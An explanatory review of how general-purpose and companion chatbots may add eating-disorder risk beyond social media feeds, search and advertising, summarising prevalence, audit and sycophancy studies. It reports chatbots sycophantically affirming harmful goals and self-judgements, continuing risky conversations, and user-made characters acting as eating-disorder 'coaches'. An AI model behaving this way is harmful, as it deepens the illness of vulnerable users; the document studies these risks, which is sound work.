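# How chatbots can add to eating-disorder risk beyond social media and search

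## Eating disorders, chatbots and the claim of added risk

An eating disorder is a diagnosed illness of eating and body image, such as anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa or binge-eating disorder. People who have an eating disorder, or are at risk of one, now ask chatbots about food, weight and their bodies. Social media feeds, search engines and targeted advertising already regularly exposed many of them to material that can make the illness worse. Some researchers argue that chatbots add further risk because they converse, adapt to the person and are available at any hour.

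### The disorders

Attia and Walsh (2022), in *Introduction to Eating Disorders*, define an eating disorder as a persistent disturbance of eating that significantly impairs a person's health or daily life. People with anorexia nervosa restrict food out of an intense fear of gaining weight, have a distorted picture of their body, and reach a harmfully low weight. People with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binge, feel out of control while doing so, and then try to compensate. People with binge-eating disorder repeatedly and compulsively overeat and are distressed by it, but don't try to compensate.

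The GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026), in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, estimate that 3.92 million people worldwide had anorexia nervosa in 2023 and 14.2 million had bulimia nervosa. Women and girls make up nearly four-fifths of the people with anorexia and two-thirds of those with bulimia. These figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which leaves out binge-eating disorder. Santomauro, Melen and colleagues (2021), in *The hidden burden of eating disorders*, estimate that 17.3 million people had binge-eating disorder in 2019, with a range of 11.3 to 24.9 million. These numbers all count people who are ill at a given time. *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that 2% to 5% of people have an eating disorder over their lifetime. Eating disorders most often start in adolescence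 or young adulthood, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Eating Disorders*.

Anorexia nervosa has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric illness. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026), which pooled 83 studies, found that people with anorexia had 5.52 times the general population's risk of death. The ratio was 4.92 for all eating disorders together, and the risk for binge-eating disorder did not differ significantly from the general population's. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, compared observed deaths with the number expected among people of the same age and sex, and got a similar ratio of 5.06. Suicide accounted for about a fifth of the deaths. The 5.06 ratio may be too high for the average case, because most of the studies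 followed patients of specialist clinics, who are likely to be sicker. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, which used English general-practice records, found a ratio of 3.49 for anorexia and no clear increase for bulimia.

Many people who eat in harmful ways do not meet the thresholds for a diagnosis, such as how often symptoms occur and for how long. The wider term "disordered eating" covers harmful eating, exercise or compensating behaviour that may fall short of a diagnosis. The official classification also includes a diagnosis called "other specified feeding or eating disorder" for people whose symptoms are milder or atypical. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that 24.6 million people had this disorder in 2019, more than had any of the three better-known eating disorders. One form is atypical anorexia nervosa, in which a person has the features of anorexia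 without being underweight, so body weight is a poor guide to who is ill.

Medical records are also a poor guide to who is vulnerable, because most people with an eating disorder never get a diagnosis or treatment. Linardon (2026), in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, attributes this to cost, stigma, distance and a shortage of trained clinicians. Any widely used chatbot is therefore likely to have many vulnerable users who could not name a diagnosis if asked.

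### Why the person asking may not see an illness

Many people with eating disorders do not see their behaviour as a symptom. Clinicians call such beliefs and behaviour ego-syntonic, meaning that the person feels them to be part of who they are and what they want. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer for Whom?* that someone may ask a chatbot for help with losing weight or exercising more without recognising that the goal itself is harmful, and that a helpful assistant may then make them better at pursuing it.

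This is less true of binge eating, which usually distresses the person who does it. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on a digital treatment for adults with binge eating, lists shame and stigma among the reasons people don't seek help. Someone who binge eats may know that something is wrong and still find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor.

In both cases the chatbot has little information beyond what the person types. Sometimes that includes an explicit disclosure, a direct statement that they have or had an eating disorder. Often it contains only implicit vulnerability, meaning signs of a disorder without any statement of illness. These signs include guilt after eating and anxiety about eating with others, which many healthy people also write about.

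Ordinary diet advice is a problem for the same reason. In Winecoff and Klyman's *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), Brittany Matheson of Stanford's medical school gives the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. People differ in their physical needs and also in how they read advice. Most readers take a guideline about healthy eating as a rough aim and may well benefit from it, but a person with anorexia may take it as a rule with no exceptions, and rigid rules about food are part of the illness. Advice can therefore do harm even when it is correct and matches what a public health agency would say.

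Disorder-relevant content is text or images about food, weight or bodies that can set off or sustain an eating disorder, including content that is harmless to most people. It includes thinspiration, meaning images or text that present extreme thinness or weight loss as a goal. For some readers, it also includes a sensible meal plan. A filter can catch a good deal of thinspiration, but blocking meal plans would take useful answers away from everyone else. Wang and colleagues also object that blanket refusals treat ordinary concerns about food and appearance as pathological.

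### How chatbots produce their replies

A rule-based chatbot selects from replies written in advance. It matches the user's message, or the button they press, to a branch of a script. Clinicians can read every possible reply before any patient does. But the script covers only what its writers foresaw, so an unexpected message gets a vague or wrong reply.

A generative chatbot composes each reply anew. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. The chatbot's software splits the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the new token included until the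 reply is complete.

A model trained only to continue text would often ramble or imitate the worst text on the web, so developers train it further to give replies that people judge helpful and safe. According to Winecoff and Klyman, this later training has contributed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's views, feelings or goals. Such agreement is a nuisance in most settings, but it can do serious harm when the user's goal is a symptom that they do not recognise as one.

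Nobody reviews a generative chatbot's reply before the user reads it. Two people who send the same message can get different replies. A reply also depends on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation or, if the product stores information from past chats, in conversations weeks before. A clinician can approve every line of a script, but can only test samples of what a generative system produces. This matters even for chatbots that start with a vetted script. Tessa, a US charity's eating-disorder chatbot, started with one, but its supplier reportedly switched it to generated replies.

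ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, built for any topic. A domain-specific chatbot is built for one purpose. Linardon uses the term for clinical adaptations of language models, but commercial and amateur products fit the description as well, and for eating disorders there are three sorts to consider:

- Support tools set out to help people who have an eating disorder or to prevent one. An example is WellnessBot, the generative chatbot that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Private Yet Social*, studied with people who had eating disorders.
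- Diet and fitness coaches help users towards a goal for their weight, shape or performance. A person with anorexia who asks one for help with losing weight is using the product as its makers intended, which makes the danger hard to see from the request.
- User-made characters are personas that members of the public write on a companion platform for themselves or others to talk to. Winecoff and Klyman cite reports of characters that acted as eating-disorder "coaches".

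A team that builds a support tool for eating disorders can involve clinicians and design safeguards for the illness. Linardon observes that general-purpose chatbots are not covered by the clinical rules that normally apply to mental health tools. Many people may still turn to them for that kind of help.

### The claim and its four parts

Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, and Kevin Klyman of Stanford University published a paper in 2025 that later appeared in the proceedings of CHI 2026, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The paper is based mainly on interviews with 15 experts, but its central claim comes from its review of earlier research. They write that generative systems share risks with social media, search and recommendation technologies, but are also interactive and personalised by design, which creates further ways for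 them to cause harm. They expect these systems to "dramatically increase both the ease and frequency" of people's encounters with disorder-relevant content.

That sentence is an inference with indirect support. The works cited beside it date from 1997 to 2022 and concern how mental illness develops when a predisposed person repeatedly encounters triggers in their surroundings. They give a good reason to care about exposure, but they cannot show whether today's chatbots increase it. Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge that they lack empirical evidence on how common or severe the risks are across different systems.

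The claim also runs together several things that need different tests. It is easier to assess as four statements:

1. Access is easier. A vulnerable person can get disorder-relevant content from a chatbot with less time, effort or skill than from a feed or a search engine. Researchers can test this fairly directly, by taking the same need to each and comparing what comes back.
2. Exposure is more frequent. Vulnerable people who use chatbots meet such content more often in total. The total is hard to measure, because an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of scrolling that would have been worse. Settling the matter would take records of what the same people see across all the services they use.
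3. Each exposure has a stronger effect. Winecoff and Klyman argue that familiar dieting messages become more potent when a system delivers them instantly and endlessly, and they cite research in which users found AI more authoritative or more engaging than other digital sources. A clean experiment would keep the words the same and change only where they seem to come from.
4. More harm results. People fall ill, get worse or recover more slowly than they would have done without the chatbot. Evidence for this has to follow people's health over time and compare them with similar people who did not use one.

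Easier access to harmful content does not necessarily mean more exposure, since people may not use what they can reach. The total effect also depends on both how often someone encounters the content and how much each encounter affects them. If a chatbot halved the number of encounters but doubled the effect of each, the total would stay roughly the same, assuming the effects simply add up, and there is little reason to be confident that they do.

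Harm also depends on what else the chatbot provides. A chatbot that makes diet advice easy to get also makes descriptions of early symptoms easy to get, and several of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed thought chatbots might help people notice a problem sooner. Chatbots could therefore make disorder-relevant content much easier to reach without leaving the average vulnerable user worse off, though a minority could still be seriously harmed.

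The evidence is stronger for some of these statements than for others. Studies of feeds, search and advertising provide the baseline for judging whether chatbots add risk. Tests of chatbots show what a system will produce when someone asks, so they mostly provide evidence about access. Single-turn tests grade one reply to one message, and multi-turn tests grade a whole conversation. These tests can quickly produce more replies than clinicians can read. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave each of three models 1,649 combinations of question and user profile. Like many researchers, they used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' replies against written criteria. Tests of chatbots cannot show how often real people ask these questions or what happens to them afterwards.

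Expert interviews can make it plausible that chatbots have a stronger effect, since clinicians know how their patients react to diet talk from other sources. Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots in this way. A case report can show that someone came to harm, but rarely that they would otherwise have stayed well. Randomised trials come closest to measuring harm or benefit because they track symptoms against a comparison group. Linardon's leading example is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health. Its participants were at high risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one, and its results do not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot that someone with anorexia uses alone.

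## What studies of feeds, search and advertising found

Researchers have good records of what social media feeds show users. The evidence is thinner for search engines, where there is one large audit, and for advertising, where it is mostly personal accounts.

### Feeds

Once someone opens a social media app, the platform chooses what they see. TikTok, the platform that eating-disorder researchers have examined most closely, plays a full-screen video at once and brings up another with each swipe. Its software uses likes, comments, viewing time, replays and how fast someone swipes away to predict what will hold their attention. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) puts the average video at about 30 seconds, so the software collects many of these signals in an hour. Someone who lingers on a diet video because it upsets them may well be shown more like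 it.

The most direct measurement comes from *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024). Participants donated their TikTok data, which listed the videos the app had shown them. The analysis covered 1.03 million videos delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy people. According to the study's abstract, as quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting, 142% more about exercise and 4,343% more that openly promote eating disorders than those of healthy people.

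The last figure means roughly 44 times as many videos, but Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) misreported it as "over 4,000 times more". *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from what appear to be the same 42 people, who received an average of 5,871 videos each over the month. An average of 39 of these openly promoted eating disorders, though half of the participants received fewer than 14 such videos. If the earlier ratio holds, the healthy group averaged about one each, so the ratio is large mainly because healthy people see almost none of this material. Still, 39 a month is more than one a day, and the count relied on hashtags, so it missed videos without a recognisable tag. The smaller percentage increases for dieting and appearance videos may matter just as much, because that material is more mainstream and harder to filter.

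The two groups used TikTok about equally, so heavier use does not explain the difference. Likes explain little of it, since people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like dieting videos but far more likely to receive them. Griffiths and his co-authors suspect that the feed responds to watch time and other passive signals. If so, people can't protect themselves just by being careful about what they like.

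Looking for help on the same platform offers little protection. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, half of 250 TikTok posts tagged as recovery content contained something that reinforced an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or romanticised illness. Participants who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The rank correlation was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match), and 0.81 after the researchers allowed for total viewing. They did not examine which kind of video came first. However, the 17 young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (2025) said they watched one video, then got many more like it and found them hard to escape.

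Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) described similar evidence from an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and manually sampled what they saw on Instagram over three months. The full story, carried by the *Deccan Chronicle*, reports that 223 of the teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. "Eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This broad category included posts that prominently displayed certain body parts or judged body types, as well as posts about disordered eating. Meta also grouped the teenagers by how they felt about their bodies rather than by diagnosis, so its threefold gap and TikTok's 44-fold gap measure different things.

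Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built the tools to catch rule violations, and most of this content didn't break its rules.

Surveys reach more people but depend on what respondents remember and how they interpret it. In Revealing Reality's *Suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders*, a survey of children published in 2025, 20% of girls and 6% of boys said they had seen content encouraging or promoting eating disorders in the past week. Of the children who had seen it, 28% said they had also seen dieting content at least ten times on a single platform that week.

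### Search

People using a search engine type a query, choose a result, and usually have to search again to see more, although the engine may use their past behaviour to help rank results. Using a chatbot also starts with a request, so search is the closer comparison for the claim that chatbots make access easier.

The main audit is *One Click Away* (2024), which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commissioned from the Network Contagion Research Institute. In March 2023, Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL for web pages, images and videos about self-injury, suicide and eating disorders, using ten search terms for each topic. The browser had no history, so the results were not tailored to a vulnerable person. The team turned off the safe-search filter for web searches. Two people classified each of the 37,647 results by the page that a single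 click opened.

Of the 12,623 results for eating disorders, 29% celebrated, glorified or encouraged the behaviour, compared with 25% for self-injury and 12% for suicide. Another 22% of the eating-disorder results aimed at prevention, 18% were ambiguous and the rest were irrelevant. Harmful results also appeared near the top, making up 22% of the first five results across the three topics. Half of the harmful results were images, perhaps because filters handle pictures less well than text.

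Someone searching in plain language would probably have met much less harmful material than the 29% figure suggests, because many of the queries used disguised terms from online communities that promote these behaviours. Across all topics, 22% of results promoted the behaviour. Disguised terms produced 19 of those 22 percentage points and ordinary words produced the other three, though some of that gap may come from the mix of terms on the list. The classification was also uncertain, since the first two coders agreed on only 65% of the eating-disorder results and the team had to settle the rest.

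The study is good evidence that a determined searcher could find such content in 2023. It recorded no real users, so it doesn't show how often people with eating disorders ran these searches or what they clicked. It also counted only content that promoted the behaviour, so a chatbot could freely give plain diet advice and still produce almost nothing that Jussim's coders would have marked as harmful.

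### Advertising

People see advertisements without asking for them. Advertisers pay for the space and can specify an audience, but the platform's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) reports that advertisers did not specify an audience for many problematic advertisements, which suggests that the platform's software selected them as relevant to the people who saw them.

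Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed 21 adults with histories of dieting, disordered eating or unhealthy body stigma. Most came from Reddit groups about intuitive eating, an approach that rejects dieting and teaches people to respond to hunger and fullness. With participants' consent, the interviewers showed them a typical weight-loss ad and asked why they might have received it and how they would react.

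Participants believed old data kept the advertisements coming. One 25-year-old woman still got weight-loss advertisements, which she traced to her behaviour at 15, when her eating disorder had become serious. Others thought the software could not distinguish an interest in rejecting diets from an interest in dieting, because both involve the same words. Participants described shame, anxiety about food and a harder recovery. One said a personalised quiz in an advertisement had led her to start a diet. Another had bought a weight-loss product while under the age limit and had a bad physical reaction.

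Many participants tried to stop the advertisements. Hiding one might remove it, but similar ones kept appearing. One participant thought that reporting every weight-loss advertisement had eventually reduced them. The controls may therefore help persistent users, but people in recovery have to keep looking at the material to use them.

These interviews give valuable detail about how repetition feels, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or why. Gak and colleagues did not inspect anyone's advertising data, so the explanations for the targeting are participants' theories. They recruited from groups that already criticised diet culture, so participants were probably unusually alert to such advertisements. But participants had trouble at first remembering specific ones, because advertisements blend into their surroundings, so people may also underestimate how many they see.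 The researchers argue that the advertisements exploit an existing vulnerability and that small harms accumulate. They do not claim that the advertisements cause disordered eating.

The UK charity Beat surveyed 182 people with experience of eating disorders for *Recovery in a disordered world*, and 64% felt that harmful advertisements had targeted them personally. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults, some of whom felt "bombarded" with diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with eating-disorder material in their feeds.

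### Moderation and its side effects

Platforms have tried to reduce exposure by removing posts and restricting searches, with mixed results. Instagram banned searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users then altered the tags so that others could still find their posts, and that the alterations grew more elaborate over time. Winecoff and Klyman note in their review that people who adopted the altered tags also participated more and endorsed the content more strongly.

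The restrictions may have backfired by drawing people into smaller and more intense groups. But the most committed users were also the most likely to follow the new tags, and they might have been just as active without any restriction. The finding does show that blocking a list of words leaves much of the material within reach. TikTok also banned a popular tag for extreme weight-loss content in 2025 after European regulators complained, but the public radio station WBHM reported that similar content was still circulating.

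*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. People expressed worries and sought support in similar ways on all three, but weaker moderation, as on X, let groups form that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

Removing too much content can also harm the people that moderation rules are meant to protect. In a study published in 2020, Feuston and colleagues spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders, and found that platforms had removed posts these people used for support or to reflect on their recovery. Winecoff and Klyman summarise the effects as a weaker sense of community and autonomy and a feeling of erasure, all of which can make recovery harder.

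Platforms still sometimes remove posts meant to raise awareness of eating disorders. Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* describes two cases. In one, a person wrote about their own eating disorder and thanked others for their support. In the other, someone who identified as a mental health professional advised people on how to avoid hurtful remarks about thin bodies. Meta initially removed the whole first post and one image from the second. Both posts discussed bodies or illness in order to help, which is hard for a filter to detect. A chatbot that refuses every question about eating disorders would also block helpful discussion.

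### What exposure can and cannot say about cause

The donated TikTok data show convincingly that people with eating disorders received more disorder-relevant content than healthy people did. They don't show that the content made anyone ill, because an eating disorder can change what someone watches, which in turn changes what the feed recommends. Meta's researchers likewise noted that their own results might reflect unhappy teenagers looking for the material. *Impact Ambivalence* (2023) found that people with eating disorders seek out food videos and pictures, sometimes to manage an urge to eat, and that the same material can trigger a binge.

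The few studies that follow TikTok users over time are weak. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues describe one that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months. It found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to rule out an effect. Another followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, which fits the idea that illness draws people to the content. However, the analysis did not separate changes within each person from lasting differences between people.

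Experiments can show cause because the researchers decide who sees what. Several have found that young women feel worse about their bodies right after watching this kind of video. *#ForYou?* (2024) found this effect after only a short exposure, but did not establish how long it lasts. A drop in body satisfaction after a few videos is also much less serious than an eating disorder. The effect could be larger in people who are already ill, since participants with eating disorders in the 2024 TikTok study compared their appearance with others on the app much more often than the healthy group did.

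The evidence on severity is inconsistent. According to Michigan State University's summary of the 2024 study, people with more severe disorders received more problematic videos. The later analysis in *Blurring the Boundaries* found no significant link between symptoms and the amount of content promoting eating disorders, but it included 42 people, so it could reliably detect only fairly large associations.

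Most of these findings would fit a feedback loop in which the illness draws a person's attention to certain videos, the feed shows more of them, and watching them makes the person feel worse, at least for a while. Nobody has yet shown how much that last step adds to an illness over months or years.

For chatbots, even evidence of exposure is missing. Winecoff and Klyman cite no public record comparable to the donated TikTok data, and none seems to exist. Researchers could build one by asking people to donate their chat histories along with their feed data, but they would have to decide how to count exposures. A simple tally would count a video that someone swiped past after two seconds the same as a meal plan that they spent half an hour refining with a chatbot.

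## How a conversation could raise exposure and its effect

A simple count ignores how long or intense each exposure is. It can still show how a chatbot could raise exposure even if its answers were safer on average than a search engine's results. The count has three parts:

weekly exposures = occasions × answers per occasion × share of answers with disorder-relevant content

In an invented example, someone searches the web about food or weight ten times a week and reads two results each time, a fifth of which contain disorder-relevant content. That makes 10 × 2 × 0.2 = 4 exposures a week. If the same person instead used a chatbot 20 times a week and read six answers each time, a tenth of which contained such content, that would make 20 × 6 × 0.1 = 12. Each chatbot answer is half as likely to contain such content, but exposure triples because the person reads 120 answers instead of 20 results.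 The share of chatbot answers containing such content would have to fall to about 3% for exposure to be equal.

Tests that grade single answers estimate only the share. The other two numbers depend on people's habits and the product's design. The model also treats the three numbers as independent, though the share may well rise or fall as a conversation gets longer. Several features of chatbots could change one of these numbers or the effect of each exposure, and the evidence is much better for some features than for others.

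### Instant answers at any hour

A chatbot replies within seconds at any time of day, so someone can ask about a worry over food as soon as it arises, when it might otherwise pass or wait for an appointment. People with eating disorders may have these worries more often, since research reviewed by Winecoff and Klyman found that words about weight and bodies catch and hold their attention more than neutral words do. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) suggests that even neutral questions about healthy eating may produce replies that add to "food noise", a sensitivity to food cues and decisions that becomes intrusive and distressing. A reply could then lead someone to ask another question, whether or not they have an eating disorder.

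Search engines are also fast and available all night, but a chatbot spares users the work of choosing among results and adapting a general page to their own case. That could matter a good deal to someone who is tired or upset, but nobody seems to have measured how many extra questions it leads to. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an assessment made with psychiatrists at Stanford, lists constant availability among the reasons teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support. Constant availability could also help someone who is frightened after a binge in the middle of the night and has nobody else to ask.

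### Privacy without judgement

People can ask a chatbot things they would be ashamed to ask a doctor, a parent or even an online forum. This could change what they ask and how often they ask it. Winecoff and Klyman note that many people with eating disorders find social situations difficult, and that a chatbot offers something like an intimate conversation without the risk of judgment.

The best direct evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, whose 26 participants valued WellnessBot because it felt private but still gave them company. All 26 had agreed to let the researchers read their chats, and two researchers monitored the conversations every day. The participants may therefore have valued freedom from judgement more than secrecy.

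Privacy may make it easier to explore early symptoms, but it could also delay treatment. Winecoff and Klyman point out that a relative's concern is often the first step towards treatment. If someone tells only a chatbot, relatives may find out later or not at all.

### Follow-up questions and offers to continue

Chatbots often end a reply with a question or an offer to do more. Someone who asks for a breakfast idea may get an offer to plan the whole week, and can accept with one word. A search engine may suggest related queries, but the person still has to open and read another page. Someone who already finds it hard to stop thinking about food could end up reading several answers instead of one because continuing is so easy.

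Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025 and found that they used follow-up questions to invite further conversation. The same year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of two OpenAI models. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the newer model, GPT-5, was more likely than GPT-4o to continue risky conversations. These tests don't show how often a vulnerable person accepts such an invitation.

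Some researchers and clinicians see a commercial motive in chatbots' offers of further help. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a commentary by the psychiatrist Dr Frances and a student, Ms Beaver, calls engagement the highest priority of chatbot programming. The commentary gives no direct evidence of what developers intended, and these offers could also come from training a model to be useful. The content of a chatbot's follow-up question matters more than the motive behind it. When someone asks how much to eat, a clinician may ask how they are feeling instead of answering. A chatbot that did the same would lengthen the conversation, perhaps to the person's benefit.

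### Memory and adaptation

Because chatbots draw on earlier messages, someone who mentions a weight goal once might get later answers about food, exercise or clothes that refer to it. More answers would then contain disorder-relevant content, even when the new question had nothing to do with weight. Winecoff and Klyman note that patients with anorexia often set more extreme goals as they lose weight. A chatbot that adapts to the latest goal could be especially risky for them, because it would base its answers on increasingly extreme goals.

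There is little evidence that this happens with eating disorders. MediaPost's *Instagram Will Allow Parents To Block AI Chatbots For Teens* describes a *Washington Post* report in which a Meta chatbot discussed suicide with a teenager's account and raised it again in later conversations. The report shows that a chatbot can return to a dangerous subject, but not how often this happens.

Information about the user can also make replies safer. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit disclosure of an eating disorder to a user's profile, the models' safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The profile was in the same message as the question, so the study didn't test memory, but a chatbot that stored such a disclosure could take it into account months later. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT used a tester's age to encourage them to talk to a trusted adult.

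A chatbot's memory could therefore help or harm, depending on what the person has told it. People who recognize their eating disorder as an illness may have disclosed it, but those whose disorder is ego-syntonic, meaning it feels consistent with their values and goals, are more likely to have mentioned only a goal such as losing weight.

### Sycophancy and shared rumination

A sycophantic chatbot can agree with a person's harsh judgement of themselves as well as approve of a harmful goal. According to Winecoff and Klyman, people in psychological distress often look for confirmation of negative beliefs about themselves, so they may be hoping for such agreement. The conversation can then become co-rumination, in which two parties keep going over the same bad feelings without resolving them. Chatbots seem capable of taking part in this, since in one study that Winecoff and Klyman cite, ChatGPT's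 replies scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after researchers gave it accounts of traumatic events.

The strongest experiments on sycophancy concern arguments between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some prompts were posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, a set that included self-harm.

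The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute where readers had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either supported what they had done (the sycophantic reply) or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the other participants.

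Participants also trusted the agreeable version 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention, and the researchers did not track whether anyone came back. If people did return more often, sycophancy would increase their exposure to the chatbot as well as the effect of each answer.

None of these experiments studied eating disorders. The closest parallel is someone with anorexia who asks whether a weight goal is reasonable, because they also want to hear that they are right. Binge eating is a less obvious match. Cheng and colleagues call a model's answer sycophantic if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them. But for someone ashamed after a binge, some reassurance like this might be kinder and safer than criticism.

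*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed users' comments about ChatGPT, found that many were irritated by flattery. Some described worse harms, including increased health anxiety, and thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk of becoming dependent. But people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their comments are weak evidence about users who take agreement at face value.

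### Feedback loops

A chatbot's agreement may do more harm when it builds up over a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature Mental Health*, 2026) describes a loop in which a user expresses a belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes the stronger version. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

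The researchers tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations about paranoia. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user who worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid user messages next, with a coefficient of 0.374. The effect of user messages on the chatbot's next messages was slightly stronger, at 0.450. Both effects held after the researchers controlled for how paranoid each side had already been.

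This shows that two copies of a language model can push each other in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the study had no human participants and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The simulation also didn't cover eating disorders. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a screening of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The screening found several cases in which chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse, mainly by worsening delusions.

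*Food Noise & False Safety* proposes a similar loop for eating disorders, in which users keep returning because the model validates their views, and the model adapts further to their preferences. A chatbot might also reinforce an eating disorder without supporting a false belief. A person could ask increasingly narrow questions about food and get accurate answers that together made their eating rules stricter, and checking each answer for errors would not reveal the problem.

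### A confident, authoritative tone

Chatbots usually write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. A web page has a named publisher and appears next to others that may disagree with it, but a chatbot often combines many sources into one answer. A single, confident answer could add to the risk for people who already read diet advice as strict rules. Choi's participants, for example, did not question WellnessBot's inappropriate replies.

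One of Cheng's experiments came close to isolating the effect of the source. It gave 801 people the same kinds of replies but told some that the replies came from an AI and others that they came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated its replies as better, but the label made no significant difference to how far sycophantic replies changed their judgement. This is evidence against the idea that people are more easily swayed simply because the words come from an AI. A notice saying "this is an AI" may therefore not protect them much.

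Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called the models "fair" or "honest" when the models were only repeating the participants' own views. The researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed instead of assigning it at random, so something else about these participants could explain the difference. If the pattern holds for diet advice, a calm answer in the style of a health leaflet could affect a vulnerable reader more than an enthusiastic one.

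### Photos and made-to-order images

Many chatbots accept photographs, so a user can upload a picture of their body and ask for an opinion. People with eating disorders tend to focus on the parts of their own bodies they dislike and the parts of other people's bodies they admire. Winecoff and Klyman cite research suggesting that this habit can lower their mood. A reply that discusses the picture in detail would direct the user's attention to the parts they dislike, even if it was complimentary. They could then upload another picture and ask again.

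An image generator can show an idealised body with the user's own age, ethnicity and hair, which may make the ideal seem attainable. Winecoff and Klyman argue that people could once dismiss the bodies in magazines as too unlike their own to matter. The user can also ask for endless variations. A search engine can only find pictures that already exist, so making pictures on request is one of the clearest ways generative systems add something new.

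The evidence for harm is still indirect. Studies have linked ordinary thinspiration to poor body image and symptoms of eating disorders, and it is reasonable to expect a personalised version to have at least as strong an effect. An experiment could test this by showing people idealised bodies that either resembled them or didn't, though running it with people who are already ill would be hard to justify.

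### Simulated companionship

Companion chatbots present themselves as friends, partners or coaches, and some general-purpose chatbots can play the same role. People may talk to a companion often and at length, and they may take a friend's advice more seriously than a web page's. Winecoff and Klyman think companions could appeal strongly to people with eating disorders, some of whom already use dieting apps as "cheerleaders". The *Psychiatric Times* commentary warns of patients who form an "us against-the-world" relationship with a chatbot or with social media.

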